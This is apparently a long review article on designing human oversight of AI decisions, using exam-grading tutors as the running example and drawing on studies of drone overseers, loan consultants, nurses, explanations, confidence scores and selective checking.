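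This result may not generalize. The groups gave up freedom on paper, after 20 minutes of a task that had frustrated them, and they could have taken it back at any time. Experts whose employer removes the same controls may feel differently. The graders also had to break the habit of doing their old job. Someone who has never graded exams doesn't have that habit and might benefit little from leaving out a button.

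Better controls also cannot fix some roles. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) recommends designing the person's role before the interface. In its invented example, a company prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. If an AI analyzes the project data and an engineer only validates the resulting requirements, the engineer gradually loses the knowledge needed to validate them. In the proposed alternative, the engineer analyzes the data without AI and proposes possible systems, and the AI then lists their advantages and disadvantages. The paper does not test this method, but its point applies to the tutors, who could not have checked 82 answers properly in 20 minutes even with better controls.

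### An experiment with one, two, four or six actions

An online experiment provides better evidence of what happens when a system takes choices away. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had people oversee a simulated delivery drone and varied how many actions they could choose from. The data come from 274 participants aged 18 to 71, after excluding six others. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) later presented the experiment in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

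Each participant watched ten 40-second videos, with sensor values such as battery level, altitude and wind speed beside the picture. Thirty seconds into each video, a signal announced a critical situation, such as a failed propeller or an obstacle ahead, and the interface highlighted the relevant values. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one. They then explained their choice in writing and learned whether the drone had crashed.

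One group could select any of the six actions, which the FAccT version calls full human control. For the other groups, a simulated AI grayed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, exactly one of the six actions saved the drone, and participants could always select it. The wrong actions that remained were tempting, since people had chosen them most often in an earlier study. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one.

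People with only one selectable action felt less autonomous than those with two, four or six. They found the task less meaningful than those with two or six actions, but the difference from the group with four was not significant. Their task load was lower than that of people with four or six actions, and they decided faster. They were right much more often than the others, but the only action they could select in the first nine rounds was the right one.

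Increasing the number of actions from two to four or six made no significant difference to average accuracy and no clear difference to autonomy or meaningfulness. The preprint concludes broadly that restricting choices improved accuracy, but the FAccT version states more precisely that only the extreme restriction to a single action improved performance.

Participants rated autonomy and meaningfulness on a scale from 1 to 7 after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. The averages below are calculated from the model estimates in the preprint.

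| Rating and number of actions | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, one | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Autonomy, two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Autonomy, four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Autonomy, six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |
| Meaningfulness, one | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Meaningfulness, two | 5.08 | 5.32 | 5.18 | 5.16 |
| Meaningfulness, four | 4.96 | 5.15 | 5.27 | 5.22 |
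| Meaningfulness, six | 5.27 | 5.36 | 5.43 | 5.38 |

Both versions of the paper conclude that the effects grew over time. This is a fair description for meaningfulness, where the gap between one and six actions was 0.31 points after the first round, 0.71 after the ninth and 0.85 after the tenth. The pattern for autonomy is less regular. The gap between one and two actions rose from 0.31 to 0.99 by the fifth round, then shrank to 0.64 and 0.51. The tenth round is also hard to compare with the others. People with a single action had followed the AI successfully nine times before it led them into a crash, and their low ratings may partly be a reaction to that. In the ninth round, before the crash, the differences were still modest, at most 0.9 points on either scale.

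### Novices with a perfect AI

The benefit of having only one action depends on the AI never being wrong in the first nine rounds. With a real system, an overseer who can only approve recommendations would have to approve the bad ones too or do nothing.

An AI does not have to be perfect, however, to outperform people who are new to the task. The preprint's estimates imply that in the first round, participants with two actions were right about half the time, no better than chance, and those with six were right about a third of the time. By the ninth round, both groups were right roughly 60% of the time. An AI that was right in 80% of situations and left only its own recommendation selectable would have saved more drones than these participants did. But when the AI was wrong, the overseer could not have prevented the crash, even if an experienced pilot would have foreseen it.

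These findings are not specific to experts, because the participants presumably had little experience with drones and no training in oversight. Faas and colleagues hypothesize, for later studies to test, that restrictions could affect trained pilots more than trained overseers, who may be used to intervening only at certain points. All ten flights also ended in an emergency, whereas real overseers would spend most of their time watching uneventful flights.

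Among participants who had at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions, by about five percentage points in the first nine rounds for each additional point on the autonomy scale. The experiment does not establish that autonomy improves performance, because the researchers randomly assigned the number of actions, not the feeling of autonomy. Increasing the number of actions from two to six did not make people more accurate on average.

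Success could also have made participants feel more autonomous, since they learned after every decision whether they had saved the drone. One of the two autonomy questions asked whether they could make decisions "about how to prevent crashes independently", and someone who is good at preventing crashes has more reason to agree. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that motivation and performance probably influence each other.

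### Motivation and training with less automation

The number of actions participants could select had no significant effect on their motivation. More motivated participants took longer but did not make more accurate decisions. Participants who found the task more meaningful also took longer. The slower participants may have been thinking harder, or the less motivated ones may have wanted to finish sooner.

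This null result applies mainly to enjoyment, because the researchers measured task motivation with one statement, "I have fun performing the task." A person can find checking important without enjoying it, and self-determination theory distinguishes these two kinds of motivation. The ratings of meaningfulness, which did change, are closer to importance. Satisfaction, measured by whether people felt fulfilled, gave almost the same results as fun. Participants also used the system for only about ten minutes. Faas and colleagues expect a loss of meaning to reduce motivation over a longer period, which is plausible but untested here. They chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small effect on motivation.

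Another experiment, reported in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua and colleagues, 2024), did find an effect on motivation. The researchers trained 102 people for a quality control task with an AI and varied how far the AI automated the choice of a decision. Compared with trainees whose AI made the choice for them, those whose AI only supported their choice felt more autonomous, were more motivated and engaged, acquired more skill, and coped better when the AI failed.

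The two experiments are compatible. Passalacqua and colleagues measured self-determined motivation, which includes doing something because it seems worthwhile, and their trainees were learning a skill that they later needed. The drone overseers with one action didn't need to learn anything, because following the AI always worked until the last round. The training experiment is more relevant to an organization that wants people to step in when its AI fails. It suggests letting new overseers practice making the decisions themselves, even if the system will later recommend most of them. For example, a tutor could grade part of an exam before seeing the AI's marks. But the experiment didn't test how much choice the same people would need in their daily work after training.

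### Choices that cannot change anything

After the tenth round, the drone overseers also answered questions about moral responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found that people with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. Those with one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt that they had known less. Having six actions rather than two again made no significant difference.

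Faas and colleagues conclude that judgments about the AI and its developer did not differ between groups, although their detailed results show one difference for the AI, between people with one action and people with six. On average, participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. This concerns Faas and colleagues because most philosophical theories do not treat an AI as capable of moral responsibility. Overseers who think an AI can be morally responsible might wrongly assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account.

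The results seem to offer designers a compromise. If they remove the options that a reliable system has identified as bad and leave two, the overseer will feel about as autonomous and responsible as with six. Faas and colleagues see the advantage for safety-critical work, but they also warn that designers could use pseudo-choices, which make people feel in control without giving them any control. Designers may be tempted to do this because people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in an earlier study.

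The experiment shows how easily this could happen. After the tenth round, in which no action could have saved the drone, Faas and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt. Participants with two, four or six actions felt more responsible for the crash than participants with one, although they had no more power to prevent it. Their sense of responsibility followed the number of buttons they could press, and perhaps what those buttons had achieved in earlier rounds. This casts doubt on the paper's statement that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

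Even in the first nine rounds, it is debatable how real the choice was, because one action saved the drone and the other crashed it. Having a choice meant being able to make a mistake. Faas and colleagues themselves argue that oversight would become ineffective if an AI left people with one suitable and one unsuitable action. A second option is useful to an overseer when it is sometimes the better one, for example because the AI's first recommendation is occasionally wrong. A designer can check this with past cases by counting how often the system left the best action available and how often that action differed from its first recommendation.

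The option to do nothing was also of little use. Participants could reject every action, but the drone would then crash, and they deliberately rejected them all in fewer than 2% of decisions. An overseer of university admissions may be better placed, since rejecting a recommendation is a real choice if it sends the application to a colleague who reads it from the beginning.

An interface can also offer a choice that is too hard to use at work. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who worked with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director was free to depart from the AI's recommendation, but had to explain any disagreement to the team, while following it needed no explanation. The director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." Interfaces that require a written reason for each correction,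 but none for accepting, could create the same imbalance. Because reasons are useful for later review, a fairer solution might be to ask for them in a random sample of accepted outputs too.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which people take the blame for an automated system's failure although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. An overseer with only an approve button risks ending up in this position, because the organization can point to a person who confirmed the decision.

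In the drone experiment, people with only one available action tended to reject the responsibility. If their employer blamed them anyway, they would at least see that this was unfair, whereas people with several useless actions might blame themselves.

The five finance workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had a milder form of the problem. Automated systems approved or denied loans, and the workers had to explain the decisions to customers. One banker said of people who were turned down, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They knew from experience that the system had not taken these circumstances into account, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result.

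Workers in this position remain accountable for outcomes that an AI now largely decides, which Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry. The clinicians in their study had less of this problem because they made the final decision and answered for it. Lee and colleagues recommend giving workers who must explain an AI's decisions a way to override the result or repair a case when they have information the system lacks. The interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they make clear that more explanation would solve only part of it. The branch managers could already name what was missing from the decision but had no way to act on it.

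### Loan consultants who changed the inputs

Some experts who lose their official influence look for another way to get it back. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large German banking group that had automated its decisions on private loans of up to 100,000 dollars. They interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 managers and 11 people from the company that supplied the system. Consultants had previously decided whether a customer got a loan and on what terms, at first without AI and later with its recommendations, which they could ignore. From 2017 they only entered the customer's details and passed on the decision. They could not overrule it and did not know how the system had reached it.

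Many experienced consultants felt that the system had reduced them to data entry assistants. Some worked out which details affected its decisions and began to change them. One said the system turned down customers who had lived in Germany for less than a year. Changing one year to two could produce an approval, because the system did not necessarily verify the figure. Another consultant thought people did this for customers who seemed nice, and perhaps also to regain a capability they had lost.

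The supplier noticed and introduced software to detect such patterns. It tolerated some manipulation by individuals but responded when cases accumulated in a branch. The bank would have to bear the losses. Strich and colleagues do not report how many consultants changed data, and the consultants' judgment was not necessarily better than the system's. The bank had introduced the system partly because too many customers were failing to repay loans that consultants had approved, and the default rate then fell. The manipulation therefore does not prove that people should have kept the final decision. It does show that removing the override button led some consultants to influence decisions through the input data instead, where their influence was harder to see.

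Consultants who were new to lending reacted very differently. Many had come from the service counter and could do this job only because the system made the decisions. They liked that they could show a customer the rejection and avoid a long discussion. One was relieved that "you can't actually make mistakes." The two groups had the same tasks and screen, but only the experienced consultants had lost a decision they used to make. This supports the suspicion that the drone experiment, with its inexperienced participants, underestimates how strongly restrictions affect experts. Strich and colleagues also point out that people without lending experience can't question a decision critically, so errors in the system may go unnoticed.

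Not all of the experienced consultants' responses were harmful. Some used the time they had saved to advise customers on savings or retirement, and some used the system's alerts to contact people whose debts were growing. These tasks gave them back some discretion, though not over the loans themselves. For loan decisions, the bank could have let consultants attach a note about a customer's circumstances and refer the case to a colleague with the authority to overrule the system. Consultants who disagreed with the system could then have done that instead of entering a false date, and the bank would have learned which rules its experienced staff considered wrong.

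## Giving experts insight into the AI's decisions

Tutors who are free to change grades still need to know which ones to change. In the co-design workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one psychologist found it hard to act as an overseer without "much information about the system", and all four groups added such information to their mock-ups. This information can also give tutors a sense of mastery, because knowing which answers the AI tends to misjudge is a skill they can improve and one that ordinary graders don't need.

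### Confidence scores and past accuracy

Three of the groups wanted to see how certain the AI was. A tutor who sees a score of 60% beside a mark knows to read that answer closely, and can also sort the answers by score. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the AI is right. Of 100 marks with a score of 90%, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are, a tutor who skips all 100 misses 30 mistakes while expecting to miss about 10.

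Developers often calculate a confidence score from the probabilities with which a language model chooses its words. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI that checks factual claims. They measured how evenly the model divided its probability between "true" and "false", and treated an even split as uncertainty. This score shows how strongly the model prefers one answer, but a model that has misinterpreted the grading scheme may strongly prefer the wrong mark. Developers therefore need to compare the scores with marks that experts have checked.

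Faas and colleagues suggest that the AI's average confidence for each type of exercise could help more than a score for each test. If the average is 95% for one type and 65% for another, the tutor learns something about the system that may still be true of the next exam. But an average can hide a few doubtful marks. With 41 answers, it is still 95% if five marks have a confidence of only 60% and the rest are close to 100%.

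One psychology group wanted to know how accurate the AI had been. Past accuracy is better evidence than the AI's confidence because it is based on results, and tutors could use it to test expectations such as their belief that the AI makes more mistakes in answers with zero or full points. The figure can mislead if the new exam differs from the old ones or if the sample is small. An AI that got 39 of 41 marks right could easily have a long-run accuracy of about 85%. If a mark counts as accurate whenever no tutor objected to it, careless checking also inflates the figure.

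### Grading policies, highlights and written reasons

The other displays concern how the AI decides on a mark. A tutor who has read the AI's grading policy can predict the points for an answer before looking at them. If the prediction is wrong, either the tutor has misunderstood the policy or the AI has not followed it. However, the displayed policy may be just the instructions the AI received, and the AI may not apply them consistently.

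Three groups wanted the interface to highlight the decisive parts of a student's answer. If the AI highlights only the wrong condition in the answer about the function "bar", the tutor may suspect that it overlooked the incomplete one. A programming group also suggested having the AI assess an answer with several prompts. If the points change with the wording of the prompt, the tutor knows that the mark is unstable. The same group considered showing an improved version of the student's answer so that a tutor could see what the AI treated as missing.

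Written reasons are easier to check than a number because the tutor can compare each statement with the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people, faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, and useful if it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a better decision. People easily confuse these qualities, but a plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

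Some methods choose which words to highlight by removing or masking one word at a time and measuring how much the output changes. This ties the highlights to the model's behavior, but it misses cases in which several words matter only together. A language model can also write reasons for its output, but these may not be the actual reasons. For example, an AI could deduct a point because an answer is short and then write that the answer is missing a condition. Even the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not reflect what determined the answer, and researchers are still examining whether their measures of this are reliable.

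When tutors check a single mark, an unfaithful reason can be good enough. If the answer is missing a condition, the deduction is justified, whatever caused it. Faithfulness matters more when tutors try to learn about the system. A tutor who believes that the AI deducts points for missing conditions won't think to check whether it treats short answers unfairly.

### Nurses and tutors with a wrong AI

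*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods that tested whether explanatory information protects people from a wrong prediction. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predicted probability of an emergency, AI annotations that pointed out relevant data, both, or neither.

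*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are the change in participants' concern divided by the gap between their ratings of emergencies and other patients without AI. For example, if they rated emergencies 7 and other patients 4 without AI, a misleading prediction that lowered an emergency from 7 to 4 would make them 100% worse.

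Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so pointing out data can also mislead people. Without the algorithm, participants easily handled some of the cases it got wrong.

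Morey and his co-authors suggest, based on further analyses, that participants did not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong. They do not think that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. If they are right, motivating nurses more would not be enough to solve the problem. However, the largest effects come from the most misleading predictions, and nearly all the participants were students. The twelve licensed nurses were too few to establish how experienced staff would react.

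Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested explanations on a task closer to grading. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognized effort rather than ability. The AI was right in 80% of cases. On the cases it got wrong, the trained tutors made the following share of errors:

| What the tutors saw | Errors when the AI was wrong |
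|---|---|
| No AI | 52% |
| The AI's judgment | 66% |
| Judgment and highlights | 65% |
| Judgment and written reasons | 75% |
| Judgment, highlights and written reasons | 72% |

Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased these errors, but highlights did not. Neither significantly affected overall accuracy, but both slowed tutors down, from about 6 seconds per case when they saw only the AI's judgment to 10 or 11 when they also saw reasons or highlights.

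Trained tutors also rejected many correct suggestions. They were right 70% of the time when they saw the AI's judgment, but would have been right 80% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the laypeople, so their training apparently gave them little advantage in this task. The result may therefore not count against oversight by experts who are skilled enough to handle the cases where the AI is weakest.

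Access to the original material may be more valuable than another explanation. Warren and colleagues gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with the AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two source documents they could open. Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and however certain it was. Those who saw written explanations opened the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. For graders, the equivalent documents are the student's answer and the sample solution. A designer could link each written reason to the passage it concerns, so that tutors read the answer as well as the AI's account of it.

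In a pilot study, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true or false. Several read the documents and largely ignored the AI, much as the graders in the workshops had marked the exams themselves. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether participants would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute time limit. Insight into an AI may be of little use if the question people are asked gives them no reason to consider the AI.

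### Whether people learn from explanations

An explanation that doesn't prevent an immediate mistake could still help someone get better at the task. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, was relevant to three questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with one of several kinds of help, and the third without help.

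The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible, so someone who goes from 50% to 70% correct scores 0.4. Each experiment compared one AI design with two forms of feedback given after participants answered. With minimal feedback, participants learned only whether they were right. Full feedback also included an explanation.

| AI design | Improvement with AI | Learning from AI | Learning from minimal feedback | Learning from full feedback |
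|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs helped people answer the immediate question. But when the AI recommended an answer, they learned no more from its explanation than from minimal feedback, even if they had given their own answer first. They did learn when they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it supported. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

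The AI in these experiments was always right, and the participants had no special expertise in nutrition. The three designs were also tested in separate experiments. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third design but to the recommended answer in the other two, so some of the additional learning may have come from the arrows.

People can also learn from an explanation shown with a recommendation if it addresses what they would otherwise have thought. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024), 628 crowdworkers chose the best exercise for fictional people, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of the AI's suggestion, pilates. A contrastive explanation states why pilates is better than resistance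 training, which a model trained on other people's answers predicts that many people would choose. For a tutor, a contrastive explanation could state why an answer deserves one point rather than none.

Participants completed five tasks without AI, then 14 with one of the designs, then five more without it. On the last five, they were right 47% of the time after contrastive explanations, 39% after ordinary ones and 32% if they had never had AI support. The difference between the two kinds of explanation is significant but amounts to less than half a question out of five.

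Contrastive explanations did not help people resist bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Resisting was difficult in this experiment because whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the alternative in the explanation was even worse. Contrastive explanations might work better if the alternative were sometimes the right answer.

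In another version, participants chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better than theirs. They learned about as much as those who saw the contrast before deciding, but felt less competent and less autonomous. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because an AI that criticizes every decision can seem like a micromanager. Making people answer first reduced overreliance in earlier research, but it didn't in this experiment, perhaps because the criticism was persuasive.

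Across all the designs with AI support, how competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. Designers who want to give experts a sense of mastery therefore need to test whether they have become better at judging cases without the AI, as well as asking whether they feel competent.

Practicing experts may engage with explanations even less than these volunteers did. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) concludes from reviews of earlier research that experts often find explanations frustrating and unhelpful, and ignore them. Some explanations are too technical, and others are irrelevant to the decision at hand.

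### Evidence for and against

If a recommendation makes people stop thinking, designers could leave it out. Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative system presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the decision to the person, whereas most explainable systems recommend an answer and then justify it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), for example, presents a prototype in which users choose a possible skin cancer diagnosis and see which features of the image count for and against it.

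The prototype calculates this with a measure called weight of evidence. In its usual form, the measure compares how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

Weight of evidence = log (probability if true / probability if false)

Suppose 60% of answers that deserve a point contain a certain phrase, but only 15% of other answers do. The ratio is 4, so the logarithm is positive and the phrase counts in favor of awarding the point. If the percentages were reversed, the logarithm would be negative and the phrase would count against awarding it.

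*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people who saw evidence of this kind made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right.

Benk and Miller (2026) found no such gain in accuracy in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as those who received only a recommendation, but took an average of 48.5 seconds instead of 28.9.

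But the groups differed in how much evidence they required before they said yes. Benk and Miller separated this from ability with signal detection theory. If H is the share of real themes that someone detects, F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly accept, and Z converts a share into units of the normal distribution, then:

Sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A tutor checking an AI's marking who catches 80% of its errors and wrongly flags 20% of its correct marks has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a neutral criterion of 0. Another tutor who catches 60% and wrongly flags 8% has almost the same sensitivity but a criterion of about 0.6. The two are about equally good at telling right marks from wrong ones, but the second wants more evidence before objecting.

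Recommendations lowered participants' criterion by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The criterion was 0.09 lower in the group that saw only evidence, but this difference was not significant. Benk and Miller call the shift from recommendations a hidden bias because accuracy alone does not reveal it.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so participants were very reluctant to say yes at first, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. That is dangerous if saying yes means accusing someone of a crime, as in the paper's opening forensic example, but it could be an improvement if people were missing too many real cases. The paper also concludes that experts are as susceptible as novices, but it can't show this because its participants were laypeople, some of whom knew more about this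 kind of puzzle than others.

In another condition, participants received a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. Their criterion fell by 0.21, about as much as with a recommendation alone. If this also holds for grading, adding evidence for and against a mark will do little to help a tutor who can already see the mark. The interface would have to hide the mark until the tutor has considered the evidence.

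Hiding the points would also return the tutor to grading, although with better information, because an evaluative system produces no decision. The tutor would then be in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. With less than 15 seconds per answer, the tutor can't grade a whole exam this way. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. A reasonable compromise would be to let most marks stand by default and hide the points only for answers that the tutor has decided to examine closely.

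Evidence for and against an answer can also mislead experts, because an AI selects it. The annotations influenced the nurses even without a prediction. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the hypotheses, in a form that people can contest. The debate could reveal evidence that one model leaves out, but the proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested as an interface.

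### Learning the task from the AI

Better explanations create another problem if experts start judging the AI by standards they learned from it. Suppose an AI wrongly gives no credit for incomplete conditions. A new tutor who learned to grade by reading its explanations may think this is how the exam works and confidently approve the mistake.

A second opinion is valuable because its errors are different. If an AI and a tutor each misjudge 10% of answers independently, they both misjudge the same answer only 1% of the time. If the tutor has learned half of the AI's errors, this rises to at least 5%. The tutor may still be just as accurate overall, in which case an employer who tested only the tutor's accuracy would not notice the change.

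The learning experiments do not show how serious this is. Gajos and Mamykina's AI never made a mistake that people could learn. Buçinca and colleagues' AI was wrong in about four of the 14 tasks, and participants still improved on average, so beginners can benefit from learning from an imperfect AI. But the average score does not show whether they also adopted some of its errors. An experienced grader has less to gain and already has a standard to compare the AI with.

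People may also never learn the task. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) cite considerable evidence that people remember less of what they are learning when they can rely on an external store, such as a computer. Simkute describes a growing gap between new experts, who understand AI but have little experience in their field, and older experts, who have that experience but understand AI less well. As the older experts retire, an organization may have fewer people who learned to judge cases before the AI arrived.

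New tutors could therefore learn from the sample solution and exams that experienced colleagues have graded, and see the AI's explanations only later. Experienced tutors could keep grading a few randomly chosen answers before seeing the AI's marks. They should compare their results with a colleague's as well as the AI's, because a tutor whom only the AI corrects will gradually learn to agree with it.

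## Choosing which outputs to check

A tutor who understands the AI's weaknesses still has to decide which of its marks to read. The groups in the workshops concluded that they should check only some of the 82 answers, and checking everything is even less practical in larger systems. In the three-month study by Faas and colleagues, the AI learning assistant had 2,493 interactions with students. No one could have followed them all as they happened, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week.

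Checking everything is also tiring. If most of the AI's marks are right, tutors spend most of their time confirming them, which workshop participants found boring. One tutor in the longer study eventually did not want "to read it anymore". An interface that helps tutors choose which marks to check can reduce how much they read and make the reading more varied, although some designs do one at the expense of the other.

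### Filters, groups and progress bars in the prototypes

All four workshop groups added a way to sort or group the answers. One programming group set aside an area for special cases, and the other designed a filter with several criteria. One psychology group let tutors select certain kinds of tasks or answers. A member of the other psychology group wanted to begin with the AI's least confident marks, "where they need me most". Some designs also brought forward students just below the passing threshold.

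Filtering shortens the list, while sorting keeps the whole list but determines what the tutor has read when time runs out. Grouping similar answers saves time because the tutor can apply the same reasoning to each one, but it makes the work more monotonous. To increase variety, Faas and colleagues instead suggest mixing types of exercise, lengths of answer and kinds of mistake.

Grouping saves the most time if the tutor can decide about a whole group at once. Suppose 12 of the 41 answers about the function "bar" contain the same incomplete condition, and the AI gave nine of them one point and three of them none. A tutor who sees the 12 together can easily spot the inconsistency and settle all the marks with one decision. Two tutors in the longer study proposed giving feedback once for a group of similar conversations. Faas and colleagues suggest that software could also summarize the AI's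 behavior in each group, but note that tutors would then read fewer of the original conversations and depend on the accuracy of the summary. They did not test either idea. If the software puts an answer in the wrong group, that answer gets the wrong decision too, so a tutor should open a few answers from each group before deciding.

Most of the prototypes had progress bars. Participants thought a bar would help only if it measured progress toward a meaningful goal, so the two programming groups used bars for small sub-goals. Such a bar might show "6 of 10 borderline answers", for example. One psychology group removed its bar.

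A progress bar can also only count the answers a tutor has opened, so a tutor who wants to fill it could click through 20 answers without reading them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, concludes that the amount of interaction is not, by itself, evidence of effective oversight. One participant described asking an agent to program something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code.

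### Twenty checks for eight errors

This invented example compares three ways of choosing which marks to check. Of 82 marks, 8 are wrong. The tutor has time to check 20 carefully, at about a minute each. Assume for now that the tutor notices every error in the marks they check.

If the tutor picks 20 marks at random, they will find 20 × 8/82 errors on average, or about 2.

Now suppose 5 of the 8 errors are among the 20 marks with the lowest confidence scores. A tutor who sorts by confidence and reads those 20 finds all 5. The other 3 errors have high scores, so the tutor never sees them. If the AI makes the same high-confidence mistakes in every exam, tutors who always read only the lowest-scoring marks will never discover them.

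The third option is to read the 15 least confident marks, which contain 4 of the errors, and 5 marks chosen at random from the remaining 67. Those 67 contain the other 4 errors, so reading 5 of them finds about 0.3 more errors on average (5 × 4/67), for a total of about 4.3.

| How the tutor chooses 20 marks | Errors found on average | What the tutor learns about the unread marks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.0 | Roughly how many are wrong |
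| The 20 least confident | 5.0 | Almost nothing |
| The 15 least confident and 5 others at random | 4.3 | Very roughly how many are wrong |

Compared with sorting alone, the mixed choice finds 0.7 fewer errors but gives some information about the marks with higher scores, though not much, because only five marks are chosen at random. In this example, all five would be right 73% of the time. Even if 17 of the 67 marks were wrong, all five would be right more than one time in five. The random checks become useful when tutors combine them across exams. Over ten exams like this one, the chance that all 50 randomly chosen marks are right is about 4%.

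Sorting has an advantage only if low confidence scores point to errors. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, all three methods would find about 2 errors. A one-point error can also decide whether a borderline student passes, but it may change nothing for a student with a very high or very low total. A tutor could therefore reserve some of the 20 checks for borderline exams, even if the AI is confident about them.

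The assumption that tutors notice every error is unrealistic. If they noticed 70% of errors whichever marks they checked, the averages would fall to 1.4, 3.5 and 3.0, and sorting by confidence would still find the most. But the share they notice may depend on how common errors are. In the example, 25% of the 20 least confident marks are wrong, compared with 10% of all the marks and 5% of the marks that sorting leaves unread. Research on attention suggests that people would notice a larger share of the errors among the least confident marks.

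### Why people miss errors

In classic vigilance experiments, people watching for rare signals often start to miss more of them after 15 to 20 minutes, according to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. One theory is that monotony lets the mind drift. Another, which Buser considers better supported, is that sustained attention uses up limited mental resources. If monotony is the cause, a more varied selection of answers should help tutors stay attentive. If tutors are instead using up mental resources, they mainly need rest, and checking only difficult answers could tire them sooner.

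The signals in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, whereas radiologists and airport screeners examine images that stay in view until they move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains. A tutor checking grades can also reread an answer if their mind has wandered.

Research on X-ray screening has found a different decline over time. Screeners detect fewer prohibited items, but they also raise fewer false alarms and decide faster. Buser interprets this as screeners becoming less ready to report an item, rather than less able to detect one. If the same happens to tutors, they will still be able to recognize a wrong mark late in a session but will be more inclined to let it stand.

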